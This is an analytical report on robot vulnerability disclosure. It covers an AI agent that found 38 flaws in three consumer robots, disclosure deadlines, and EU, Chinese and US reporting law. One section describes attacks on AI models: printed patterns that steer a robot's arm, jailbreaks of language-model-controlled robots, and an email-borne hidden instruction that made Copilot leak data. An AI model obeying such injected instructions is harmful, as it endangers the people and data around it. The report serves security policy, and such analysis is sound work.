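In March 2026, a team led by Alias Robotics reported that an AI agent had helped it find 38 vulnerabilities in three consumer robots in about seven hours. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) argue that AI now finds robot flaws faster than manufacturers and public databases can deal with them. Their co-authors include Olivier Laflamme, who later reported the G1 EDU flaws to Unitree, and Lucas Apa of IOActive, who had attacked Universal Robots' arms in 2017.

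### Three robots in seven hours

The agent, called CAI, is open-source software from Alias. It uses language models to plan an attack, run security tools and choose what to try next. The team gave it only the name of each product, though a person guided the work and stepped in when a test reached a company's servers.

| Robot | Critical | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow, a robot mower | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
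| Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton for walking | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| HOBOT S7 Pro, a window cleaner | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 17 |

The total slightly overstates the findings. Two of the window cleaner's "high" entries are privacy failings with no severity score, and two of the mower's entries largely describe the same lack of encryption. The team found two of the exoskeleton's flaws only by reading code, without a working attack. But the worst findings were basic flaws that let all three products accept some connections without a login.

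The exoskeleton is the most worrying of the three because a person wears it. It accepted motor commands from any Bluetooth device in range, so a stranger might interfere with the wearer's leg movements on a staircase. The window cleaner accepted movement and motor commands in the same way, from up to about 70 metres away according to the radio module's datasheet. An attacker might switch off its suction and make it fall on someone below, unless a safety rope held it. The team could see 267 connected mowers through Hookii's servers and could have sent commands to any of them. The paper describes no test of the mowers' blades, of the exoskeleton on a wearer or of the window cleaner losing suction on a window.

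The severity scores again do not account for injury. A possible programming error that might reverse a motor setting in the exoskeleton scored 8.0, while access to Hypershell's support mailbox scored 9.7. Mayoral-Vilches had helped design RVSS to correct this kind of result, but the team used CVSS 3.1.

CAI saved less time than the study's summary suggests. The summary mentions "months" of specialized research, but the team estimates that human experts would need 33 hours, nearly five times as long as CAI took. In the one direct comparison, a separate human team examined the exoskeleton and got similar results in about five hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe their timings as approximate and uncontrolled, and they acknowledge that three robots can't represent the whole market. They also argue that attackers no longer need expertise in robots. That may be true, but the study is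 weak evidence of what a beginner could do because people with a great deal of expertise supervised the tests.

### What the manufacturers answered

The team tried to contact all three manufacturers before publishing. Hypershell replied that it "is not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". The study reports no answer from Hookii or HOBOT. It also gives no dates for the contacts, so the length of the embargo is unknown.

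A refusal like Hypershell's is a good reason to go to a coordinator. CISA or CERT/CC could have pressed the company or warned people who wear the exoskeleton, but the team doesn't mention contacting either. The team says it withheld the details of its attacks until patches were available, but a company that won't read reports may never release one. The published study also includes login details and enough about the robots' commands to save an attacker a good deal of work, despite the team's decision to withhold details.

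The team also went further into Hypershell's systems than it needed to. After finding the mailbox password, it downloaded the 20 most recent messages. It used another credential to reach a database of customers' support requests. Under CISA's guidance, finders should do no more than confirm a flaw, and a successful login would have done that without exposing customers' correspondence.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say East Asian manufacturers often ignore or decline reports from foreign researchers, and they see Hypershell's answer as part of that pattern. The pattern is less clear than they suggest, because Universal Robots and ABB, both European, left flaws unfixed for years, and Unitree paid Laflamme for his reports five months after the study appeared.

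Alias has a commercial interest in the study's conclusions. It develops both CAI and a defensive product, the Robot Immune System, which the study recommends extending with AI. A European grant for that product paid for part of the research. In the preface to his thesis, Mayoral-Vilches wrote that he had set out to create AI that hacks robots better than any human and had largely succeeded. The flaws are probably real, since the team demonstrated most of them, but the claim that only AI can now defend robots needs support from someone who doesn't sell the defence.

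### More reports than people can handle

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that the system for handling vulnerability reports is failing at every stage. They cite a finding that 93.4% of new CVE entries in 2024 waited months for analysis in the US National Vulnerability Database. They also cite research in which AI reproduced attacks from published CVE entries at an average cost of $2.77 each. They did not request CVE numbers for their own 38 findings because they think the numbers mainly give researchers credit and do little to get flaws fixed.

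That decision doesn't help owners, because a hospital or workplace that checks the catalogue before buying exoskeletons won't find these flaws. The Unitree and Yarbo entries had errors and gaps, but other people could use them to correct the scores and record which versions were affected.

There is stronger evidence of a backlog outside robotics. Anthropic uses its models to search open-source software and publishes a running count:

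| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws. That share should rise, because some reports were only days old. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside firm's review, so some may be false alarms. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can report.

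Some of this software ends up in robots. Anthropic's list includes flaws in the Linux kernel and in open62541, which many industrial machines use to exchange data. A robot maker has to notice that a patch exists, add it to its firmware and test the result. AI can shorten the first two steps, and Anthropic includes a suggested fix in its reports when it can. But checking that a heavy arm stops in time after the update takes about as long as it did before.

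The US government has started a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate the handling of flaws found by AI. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought its promises were overblown but that it could help organizations decide what to patch first. In August, the standards agency NIST asked for ideas on modernizing the National Vulnerability Database. One response, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, proposes four structural changes to rebuild the CVE system.

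### Shorter deadlines because of AI

Citing AI, Project Zero is cutting its 90-day deadline to 30 days by 2028, and Anthropic is cutting its own to 30 or 45 days for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic also changed two less prominent rules, which could matter as much to a robot maker as the shorter deadlines.

| Anthropic's rule | Old period | New period |
|---|---|---|
| Referral to a coordinator if nobody replies | After 30 days | After 15 days |
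| Full technical details after a patch | 45 days later | 30 days later |

Under the referral rule, a company that ignored a report would hear from a coordinator after about two weeks. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a maintainer who is making progress to ask for another 14 days.

Project Zero had made an earlier change to increase transparency. In July 2025, it announced a trial of naming the manufacturer, the product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw, without changing the 90-day limit (Willis, 2025). If the product were a robot, a factory using it would at least know to expect an urgent update, although the notice would contain no advice on what to do until then.

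Other organisations have not set new deadlines. The Zero Day Initiative still gives manufacturers 120 days. If a manufacturer then has no reasonable explanation for the delay, the Initiative publishes a limited advisory with a mitigation, which suits a robot better than releasing every detail at once. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no strict timeline for flaws its systems find, and the company usually waits for the manufacturer's consent before publishing. It may publish without consent for several reasons, including when disclosure is essential to protect safety. Few policies treat danger to people as grounds for publishing, but this one does not specify how soon publication would follow.

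Project Zero is moving to a 30-day deadline gradually because the manufacturers it consulted raised several objections. One was that a very short deadline would lead companies to put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious flaws reported by other people. This could easily happen at a robot maker with a small security team. Its engineers might spend a month on a flaw in a video library because Google will publish it on a fixed date, while a student's report about the emergency stop waits. Another objection was that companies unable to meet the deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich accepted that delay still has short-term benefits.

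Finders can also struggle to keep their own deadlines. In June 2026, VulnCheck reported that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the company's 90-day limit without publication and another 168 would reach it within 30 days. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws were still overdue and gave their maintainers 30 more days. The extra time may have protected users, but manufacturers will take a 30-day deadline less seriously if the finder has often missed a 90-day one.

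AI also makes it harder to warn owners while keeping the flaw itself secret. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer who used AI agents to find an unpublished flaw after learning only roughly what it was about. In the earlier model, a limited warning was assumed to lead to one exploitation a month among unprotected robots, and secrecy to 0.5, so a warning was worthwhile if just over half the owners responded. If AI raises the first rate to five, 90% of owners have to respond. If AI also helps attackers find the secret flaw, raising the second rate to two, the required share falls to 60%. Warnings are therefore still useful, but they should reveal as little as possible, for example by telling owners to take the robot off the network without naming the service that contains the flaw.

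A patch can also reveal the flaw, as Silvanovich warned. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that the security expert Himanshu Anand thinks the assumptions behind the 90-day period no longer hold, including the assumption that the finder is probably the only person who knows about the flaw. A factory that waits for a planned stop in August to update its robot arms could be exposed for months to an attack that someone worked out on the day the firmware was released. Robot makers should therefore send a mitigation with the patch, even when they consider the flaw fixed.

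Fox (2026), writing for the software company Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that disclosure still needs a process that people run and trust, however fast AI works. The slow physical checks on a robot are a good example of work that a deadline shouldn't cut short.

### When the weakness is in the model

Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction in words into movement commands. The model learns from recorded examples, so programmers don't write a rule for each movement. What it learns is spread across millions or billions of numbers called weights.

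The flaw that allowed access to Unitree's G1 EDU through its chatbot was in the ordinary software around the model, so a code change could fix it. A weakness in the model itself is harder to deal with. Suppose a finder discovers that a printed pattern on a box makes a warehouse humanoid swing its arm at the person beside it. The robot's software is running as its programmers intended, and nobody has stolen a password or broken any encryption.

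In 2024, a team at the University of Pennsylvania reported that it had gotten three robot systems controlled by language models, including one on a Unitree Go2, to accept harmful instructions. The team told the robots' manufacturers and leading AI companies before publishing. No single company could have repaired all three systems, because they used different models and different robots.

**Testing a fix.** There may be no faulty line of code to correct. The manufacturer can retrain the model, filter its inputs or limit what the robot does with its commands, but each of these may only make the dangerous movement rarer. If the pattern still causes that movement with probability p, the chance that it fails in all of n independent trials is (1−p)ⁿ. After 100 trials without a dangerous movement, engineers can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3%. To show that it is below one in a thousand,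 they need about 3,000 such trials, which take 50 hours on one robot at one trial a minute. A simulator is faster but may not reproduce the camera and lighting. The result also applies only to the pattern they tested, and a slightly different one might still work.

Project Zero already had trouble agreeing with manufacturers on whether ordinary flaws were fixed. Under its new policy, the publication date no longer depends on whether a flaw is fixed. A set date would also end arguments over whether a flaw in an AI model was fixed, but it could mean publishing a pattern that exploits the flaw while robots still respond to it.

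Manufacturers often train a model further to teach it a new task or adapt it to a new robot. In language models, this can weaken earlier safety training even when the new examples are harmless. A robot that was fixed to ignore a pattern in version 2.4 might respond to it again in version 2.6, even though nobody changed the fix. Bugs also return in ordinary software, but engineers can usually check whether the corrected code is still there. With a model, they have to repeat the finder's test on every release. The manufacturer should therefore list the versions it tested in the advisory, instead of promising that all later ones are safe.

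Several manufacturers may build robots on the same AI model. The same wrong command could make a small desktop arm knock a cup off a table and a large humanoid break someone's ribs, so each manufacturer has to assess the danger for its own machine. Each also has to test its own version of the model, because further training may have removed the weakness or made it worse.

The finder should normally tell the model's developer first, since the developer is best placed to know who uses the model. When a vulnerability pattern affects many software projects, Anthropic aims to inform everyone affected and give them what they need to respond before it publishes. The same approach would work for a model that a developer licenses to six robot makers. If the model runs on the developer's servers, one change can protect every robot that uses it. If anyone can download the weights, the developer can't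 recall the copies and may not know which robots contain them.

### Whether model behaviour should get a CVE number

The CVE programme's rules describe a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A printed pattern that takes over a robot's arm arguably harms integrity, because an outsider is controlling the machine. People who favour CVE numbers for such cases can also point out that the manufacturer, factory and coordinator need a common name for the problem. At least one issuer of these numbers, LAB R7, includes AI-controlled machines in its scope.

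The case against assigning CVE numbers to model weaknesses is mostly practical. A CVE entry normally lists affected and repaired versions, but a model's weakness may decline gradually and return later. It's also unclear what to count. Numbering each misleading pattern separately could produce thousands of entries for one model, while a single entry for "can be misled by images" would apply to nearly every model and could never be closed. Some harmful behaviour also involves no outsider. If an owner talks a robot into hitting someone, security teams may reasonably call that a safety failure instead of a vulnerability, because the owner was authorized to use the robot.

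Microsoft's handling of a 2025 flaw in its Copilot office assistant suggests a way to distinguish a flaw in one product from a weakness that many language models may share. Aim Security found that instructions hidden in an email could make Copilot leak a customer's data, and reported this early in the year. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and published it in June as CVE-2025-32711. The CVE number covers Copilot, which Microsoft controls and can test, but not every language model that might follow a hidden instruction.

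A robot could get a number on the same basis if an outsider can make a particular product move in a way its owner hasn't allowed and someone else can repeat the test. The warehouse humanoid would qualify, and its entry would list the manufacturer and software version. The developer of the underlying model could separately notify its customers of the general weakness. Some cases would still be hard, such as a pattern that works once in 500 attempts, but an arm that hits someone at that rate is dangerous enough to record.

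Until the manufacturer has a better model, the most useful protection is outside the model, such as a separate safety controller that limits the arm's speed and force regardless of what the model commands. The limits have to be low enough for people to work nearby, which makes the robot slower. They also don't prevent every danger, since a humanoid that gently pushes someone at the top of a staircase may stay within all of them.

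## Legal reporting deadlines in the European Union and China

Robot makers can ask a finder or a coordinator for more time, but they can't negotiate the reporting deadlines in EU and Chinese law. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. Under China's 2021 rules, a manufacturer must report a flaw to the authorities within two days of learning of it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. A company in Shenzhen that sells robots in Germany has to comply with both. Neither law sets a fixed deadline for repairing the flaw.

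### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network, which includes nearly all the robots discussed so far. Medical devices are exempt because they have their own EU rules, so makers of surgical robots don't report under the Act. The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. Most other duties, including the duty to repair vulnerabilities, start on 11 December 2027.

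A manufacturer has to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe incident that affects a product's security. The Act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires three reports in each case:

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller notice | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
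| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notice |

The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines both run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. The early warning can be very short, and for an exploited flaw it mainly lists the EU countries where the product is on sale. The fuller notice describes the flaw and the attack in general terms, and anything users can do to protect themselves. The final report on an exploited flaw adds the flaw's severity, details of the repair and whatever the company knows about the attacker.

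All three reports go through one online platform, simultaneously reaching ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT). The CSIRT is normally the one in the country where the company makes most of its decisions about product security. A Chinese company with no such base in the EU reports in the country of its authorised representative. If it has no representative, it reports in the country of its main importer, or if it has no importer, its main distributor. If it has none of these, it reports in the EU country where it has the most users.

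The CSIRT then informs its counterparts in the other countries where the product is sold. It also gives national market surveillance authorities, which can act against unsafe products, the information they need to enforce the Act.

The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and how to limit the danger. The Act sets no deadline in hours for this, but a CSIRT may warn users itself if the manufacturer is too slow.

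An integrator can have the same duties as a manufacturer. If a firm substantially modifies a robot arm and then supplies it to a factory, the firm counts as the manufacturer for the parts its changes affect, or for the whole robot if the changes affect the whole robot's security.

### Why a private report doesn't count

A finder's private report doesn't start the 24-hour reporting deadline. EU lawmakers wrote in the Act's explanatory introduction, the recitals, that manufacturers should not have to report flaws found through good-faith testing. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a flaw as actively exploited only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission.

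Publishing an attack doesn't meet that definition either. When Makris and Finisterre released working attack code for Unitree's robots, the company would not have had to report the flaw unless it had evidence that someone had used the code maliciously. None of the robot cases described so far includes a confirmed malicious attack, so the duty to report exploited flaws would probably not have applied to any of them.

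Injury isn't a criterion in the Act's reporting rules. The Act defines a severe incident by its effect on a product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or by the introduction of malicious code. An emergency stop is surely an important function, so an attack that disables it might qualify. But the recitals describe severe incidents more narrowly, as attacks on the manufacturer's own development, production or maintenance, such as malicious code slipped into its updates. A manufacturer has the same 24 hours to report an attack whether it makes a robot break someone's arm or a router leak a password. Ignoring injury does little harm after an attack, since 24 hours is already very short. It matters more before an attack, when manufacturers don't have to tell a CSIRT about a flaw that could kill someone.

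Manufacturers also need to recognize an attack. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a customer complaint, a distributor's message or a media report can start the time limit. But a complaint that a mower drove into a pond is weak evidence of an intruder, so the company needs records of who sent the command. A manufacturer with poor records may therefore have less to report than a careful one, even if attackers use its robots more often.

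Private vulnerability reports will carry more legal weight in the EU from December 2027, when manufacturers will need a disclosure policy and a single point of contact that doesn't rely only on automated tools. With such a contact, Finisterre would not have had to write to 13 Unitree addresses. An importer or distributor that learns of a vulnerability will have to tell the manufacturer without undue delay. If the product presents a significant cybersecurity risk, it must also alert the authorities immediately, even if no attack has occurred.

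Manufacturers will also have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Lawmakers expect longer periods for industrial equipment. The duty to report exploited flaws continues after support ends, according to Addleshaw Goddard. This partly fills a gap in robot makers' own policies, most of which exclude old models. However, a company that reports an attack on an unsupported robot arm doesn't have to repair it.

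### When a CSIRT may hold back a report

A report about an unrepaired flaw is valuable to attackers, and the platform could spread it to 27 countries. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) therefore allows the first CSIRT to delay informing the others if the risks of sharing outweigh the benefits and ordinary handling restrictions aren't enough. At least one of these conditions must also apply:

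- The manufacturer expects to provide an effective mitigation within 72 hours.
- The report contains enough information for someone to build an attack.
- The CSIRT can share a partial report that still lets the others protect people.
- The CSIRT is already acting as an intermediary in a coordinated disclosure.

Under the first condition, the CSIRT must share the report if the mitigation doesn't arrive in time. In a coordinated disclosure, the CSIRT can wait until the parties consent, but no longer than strictly necessary. A CSIRT may also withhold a report from a counterpart that can't keep it confidential, for example because hackers have broken into its systems.

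These delays affect only the other national teams. The manufacturer still has to inform affected users, and ENISA normally sees the report at once. In particularly exceptional cases, such as when further sharing would create an imminent high risk, ENISA at first receives only general information. The partial report is the best option for a robot, because a Spanish CSIRT can tell owners to take a mower offline without knowing which command moves it.

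### The first months of reporting

The platform opened on 11 September 2026, as planned. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reported that companies have to type each notice into a web form because the first version does not support automated filing. By mid-October the platform was still available only in English.

The platform's 72-hour counter has a fault that could confuse a company during an emergency. It adds 48 hours to the time of the early warning. If a robot maker sends its warning two hours after learning of an attack, the platform shows the fuller notice as overdue after 50 hours, although the law still allows 72. ENISA plans to correct the fault.

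More importantly, finders can't use the platform. The Act lets anyone report a vulnerability voluntarily, but ENISA has postponed voluntary reporting through the platform and warns that the receiving team might mark such submissions as invalid. A finder worried about a dangerous robot should contact a national CSIRT directly. ENISA's published answers don't include a count of the reports received since September, so it is too early to judge whether the duty has led to faster warnings.

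No later amendment has changed the reporting dates. In February, *EU Commission sets out details for single-entry cyber incident reporting platform* (Tar and Bertuzzi, 2026) described plans for one entry point for incident reports under several EU laws. The member states agreed their position on simpler cyber reporting on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The wider package, the Digital Omnibus, was still a proposal heading into negotiations (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

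### Machinery and product safety law

EU safety law can require a report before any attack takes place. The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It treats tampering with a machine's safety-related controls as a safety problem. Manufacturers must design control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to create a hazardous situation. They must also protect safety-critical software against accidental or deliberate corruption, and the machine must record evidence of changes to that software.

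Both requirements would have been relevant to IOActive's 2017 attack on Universal Robots' arms, which changed the safety limits and hid the change from a common check. With a record that the attacker couldn't alter, the integrator would have known what to restore. The manufacturer would also have needed a good reason to call an intruder on a factory network unforeseeable. But the regulation covers only machines placed on the market after it starts to apply, so it will not improve the thousands of arms already in use.

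If a manufacturer has reason to believe a machine breaks the regulation, it must immediately make the machine comply, withdraw it or recall it. If the machine also endangers people, the manufacturer must immediately inform the authorities in every EU country where it sells the machine. A finder's report that outsiders can defeat a robot's emergency stop could well trigger this duty. This is one of the few rules under which physical danger leads to earlier escalation, although it involves telling a regulator, not publishing the flaw. As with the FDA's method, the weakness is that the manufacturer makes the first judgement about the danger.

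Consumer products also come under the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024. A company that believes its product is dangerous must act immediately, warn consumers and notify the authorities through the Safety Business Gateway, an online portal. The safety assessment includes protection against hackers if an attack could make the product dangerous. For a robot mower, machinery law takes priority for the dangers it covers, but the manufacturer must still use the portal to report accidents that cause death or serious injury, without undue delay, to the country where they happened.

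### China's two-day rule

China's rules have applied since 1 September 2021 and cover companies that make or supply network products in China. These include Unitree, AgiBot, UBTECH and ECOVACS, at least for the connected robots they sell there. According to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, companies must pass vulnerability reports to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. They must also keep records of incoming reports for at least six months.

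A private report is therefore enough to start the Chinese deadline. If Makris in Germany reports a flaw to a manufacturer in Hangzhou, the ministry should know about it two days later, even though he has no duties under Chinese law and may not want a government to know. The company has to name the product, model and version and describe the flaw's technical features, possible harm and reach.

Some early accounts exaggerated China's rules. The company that supplies a product must report a vulnerability to the government within two days, while independent finders are only encouraged to report to the ministry. Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) wrongly reports that anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government. According to The Hacker News' *China's New Law Requires Vendors to Report Zero-Day Bugs to Government*, the rules also say that nobody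 may "illegally" collect, sell or publish vulnerabilities, which leaves room for ordinary research. The Record's summary implies that all collecting and publishing is illegal.

The limits on that research are still strict. Finders normally may not publish a flaw before the manufacturer provides a fix. A finder who thinks earlier publication is necessary must discuss it with the manufacturer and report to the industry and police ministries, which assess the case. Finders may not release tools made to exploit a flaw, and during major national events they need the police ministry's approval to publish at all. Makris could not lawfully have published his Unitree or Yarbo findings from Shanghai the way he did.

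The rules also forbid finders to exaggerate a flaw's danger. This could discourage useful warnings about robots, because researchers often can't test whether an attack would injure someone without putting a person at risk. If a finder writes that a hijacked humanoid might crush a child's foot, officials might consider that an exaggeration rather than a fair inference.

China also bars anyone who finds an unpublished flaw from sharing its details with any overseas organization or person other than the product's manufacturer. A Chinese team that discovers a flaw in a Universal Robots arm can write to the company in Denmark, but if the company doesn't answer, the team can't take the unpublished details to CISA or CERT/CC.

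### Official reasons and critics' fears

The government presents the rules as protection for users. According to Mok (2021), in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, manufacturers must ensure that flaws are patched and reasonably released in good time, and help users take precautions. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, explains the two-day limit by how quickly information about flaws can spread through internet platforms and the media.

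China's approach makes some sense, because the ministry can press a slow manufacturer for a fix without giving attackers the details. A Western finder applies that pressure by threatening to publish. But if the ministry chooses not to act, the finder has no disclosure deadline to use as leverage, and owners may never hear about the flaw.

Critics fear that the Chinese state will use the reports for its own hacking. It often learns of flaws months before a patch exists. The industry ministry shares the reports with the national emergency response centre and a notification centre linked to the police ministry. Duan and Xie, two lawyers who reviewed the rules, list the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the police ministry as the bodies in charge. The rules therefore give security officials early access, though this doesn't prove that anyone has used a report to attack a robot. A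 government with that knowledge would probably be more interested in a robot's cameras and network connection than in controlling its arms.

The ministry does expect prompt reports. In December 2021 it suspended Alibaba's cloud business from an information-sharing partnership for six months. One of the company's engineers had found the Log4j flaw, a very serious weakness in widely used software, and reported it to the software's developers in the United States without promptly telling the ministry.

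Critics also say that China's collected vulnerability reports are a tempting target. The title of Vumetric's *So nice of China to put all of its network zero-day vulns* (2021) mocks the idea that no one will think of breaking into such a database. The EU's platform also gathers sensitive reports in one place, but a thief would gain less from it because it mainly receives reports of flaws that attackers already know. That difference will narrow once ENISA accepts voluntary reports of unexploited flaws.

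### One mower under both systems

Suppose a company in Shenzhen launches a robot mower in China and the EU in February 2027. Its authorised representative is in Germany, and it has no other base in the EU. The events below are invented, but the legal deadlines are real.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A finder in Germany privately reports that outsiders can drive the mower over the internet | No report due under the Cyber Resilience Act |
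| 3 March | The company is still checking the report | Report to the Chinese ministry due |
| 8 March | Engineers confirm the flaw and find that an outsider can also start the blades | Immediate notice to EU safety authorities if the mower breaks the Machinery Regulation and endangers people |
| 12 April, 09:00 | A French shop forwards a complaint about a badly cut foot, and the company's records show an intruder was driving | The 24 and 72 hours begin; affected users must be told; accident report to France due without undue delay |
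| 13 April, 09:00 | The company has no fix yet | Early warning to the German CSIRT and ENISA due |
| 14 April | The company tells all owners to take their mowers offline | The 14 days for the final report may begin |
| 15 April, 09:00 | Engineers are testing new firmware | Fuller notice due |
| 10 May | The company releases the firmware | The 14 days begin now if the earlier advice didn't count |

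The final report is due on 28 April if the advice to disconnect counts as a mitigation, and on 24 May if only the firmware counts. The Commission's rules on delayed sharing list user guidance as an example of an effective mitigation. The company would therefore be wise to report by the earlier date and add the repair details later.

The Chinese ministry's deadline falls 41 days before the German CSIRT's. The notice to safety authorities in March could narrow this gap, but only if the company admits that its new product is dangerous. The company might have prevented the cut foot in April by telling owners on 8 March to disconnect their mowers, which it could have done without explaining the attack.

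The finder could help by also contacting the German CSIRT on 1 March. The CSIRT could then press the company and prepare advice for owners. The finder is outside China and can also set a disclosure deadline, though a 45-day deadline would expire on 15 April, three days after the company learned of the injury.

The two laws may also conflict, because the company has to describe an unpublished flaw to European authorities while China restricts giving such details to overseas organizations. The Chinese restriction appears in an article about people who find and publish vulnerabilities, so it probably isn't aimed at a manufacturer reporting on its own product. The EU's fuller notice also requires only general information about the flaw. Even so, the company should settle the question with its lawyers before it sells the first mower, because the 24-hour deadline leaves too little time to ask a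 ministry for permission.

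## When US regulators step in: recalls, hazard reports and the 2026 import restriction

The United States has no equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act for connected products. Which federal agency can act on a dangerous robot flaw, and what it can demand, depends mostly on where the robot is used. In July 2026 the government took a much blunter measure and blocked new foreign-made mobile robots from the US market, partly because of flaws that researchers had disclosed.

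### What CISA can and cannot order

CISA negotiates publication dates and issues advisories, but it can't make a manufacturer repair or recall a product, and a company can ignore the agency. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* reports that the researcher Dennis Giese told CISA about a flaw in the app for Dreame's robot vacuums, and that Dreame didn't respond to CISA's queries.

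CISA has somewhat more power to find owners, because Congress lets it subpoena internet providers to identify organizations running vulnerable equipment related to critical infrastructure. CISA could use this power to find hospitals whose robots are exposed to the internet, but not people with robot mowers, because the law exempts household devices.

CISA can give orders to federal civilian agencies about the systems they run. On 10 June, it issued its current order on patching, Binding Operational Directive 26-04 (CISA, 2026), which updates earlier directives on internet-facing systems and known exploited flaws. Smith (2026) reports that agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to meet the new deadlines. In some cases they must also check whether an attacker got in before they installed the patch. This check is valuable for a robot because malicious software already on the machine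 could block the update.

Smith says the three-day deadline applies to flaws that meet all four of the directive's criteria, including known exploitation. By that account, the Universal Robots, Yarbo and Unitree flaws would not have qualified, because CISA had recorded no exploitation when it assessed them. The Record had reported that three criteria were enough. If so, a robot flaw could qualify without any known attack. The directive can also apply to a robot because of the ordinary software inside it. If attackers are exploiting a flaw in the Linux kernel, a federal laboratory may have to patch its robot dog as well as its servers.

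The directive reaches few of the people who work beside robots. According to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, a June 2026 legal alert, the directive doesn't apply to federal contractors, though agencies must review their contracts with companies that run systems for them. CISA's enforcement has also been mild. SecurityWeek reported in *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* that under the 2021 directive, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

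### The Jeep recall of 2015

Carmakers answer to a stronger regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order a recall of vehicles with a safety defect. A manufacturer that identifies such a defect must tell the agency within five working days. The best-known use of this system for a security flaw was in 2015.

Two American researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, hacked into a Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment system's mobile connection. From there they could interfere with the transmission, the brakes and, in some conditions, the steering. They shared their work with the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, for nearly nine months. On 16 July 2015 the company released a software update, which owners had to install from a USB stick or have a dealer install.

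Five days later, *Wired* published an account by Andy Greenberg, who had been driving the Jeep on a highway near St. Louis when Miller and Valasek cut its transmission from miles away. Greenberg had agreed to take part but the drivers around him had not, so the demonstration is open to the same criticism as Makris's first test on a stranger's mower. On 24 July, three days after the article appeared, Fiat Chrysler announced a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles.

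The update existed before the recall, which obliged the company to get it into the cars. In a recall, a carmaker must write to registered owners, repair the vehicles for free and report to NHTSA how many it has repaired. Fiat Chrysler posted owners the update on USB sticks. The day before the recall, it had also arranged a block within the mobile network, which protected cars even if their owners did nothing. Unitree's and Yarbo's server repairs later protected their robots in much the same way.

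Fiat Chrysler maintained that it had found no defect and was acting out of caution, so no court had to decide whether a car that strangers can hack is defective. The company recalled the vehicles even though there was no known injury or malicious attack. Miller and Valasek left out part of the attack when they published the technical details that August.

A similar recall would be harder for robots. American states register cars, so a manufacturer can find somebody who bought a Jeep second-hand, but nobody keeps such a register for robot arms or mowers.

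### Hazard reports for household robots

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers most products that people use at home, which would normally include robot vacuums and mowers. Under section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company must report to the commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports either of these conclusions:

- The product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard.
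- The product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

Companies must also report breaches of safety rules. The duty to report applies to importers, distributors and retailers as well as manufacturers. A company that isn't sure whether it has to report may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days.

The CPSC's reporting rule can apply even if nobody has been hurt and no attacker has used the flaw. A private email from the person who found the flaw could therefore start the CPSC's 24-hour deadline, although it wouldn't start the one in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The CPSC's rule is closer to the EU's Machinery Regulation in that both depend on danger to people.

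For example, Makris first contacted Yarbo about its mower on Sunday, 12 April 2026. If his message made clear that outsiders could drive a heavy machine with blades, ten working days of investigation would have ended on 24 April, almost two weeks before he published. If Yarbo could reasonably claim to have understood the danger only on 8 May, when it accepted his main findings, the report would have been due the next day, because there was little left to investigate.

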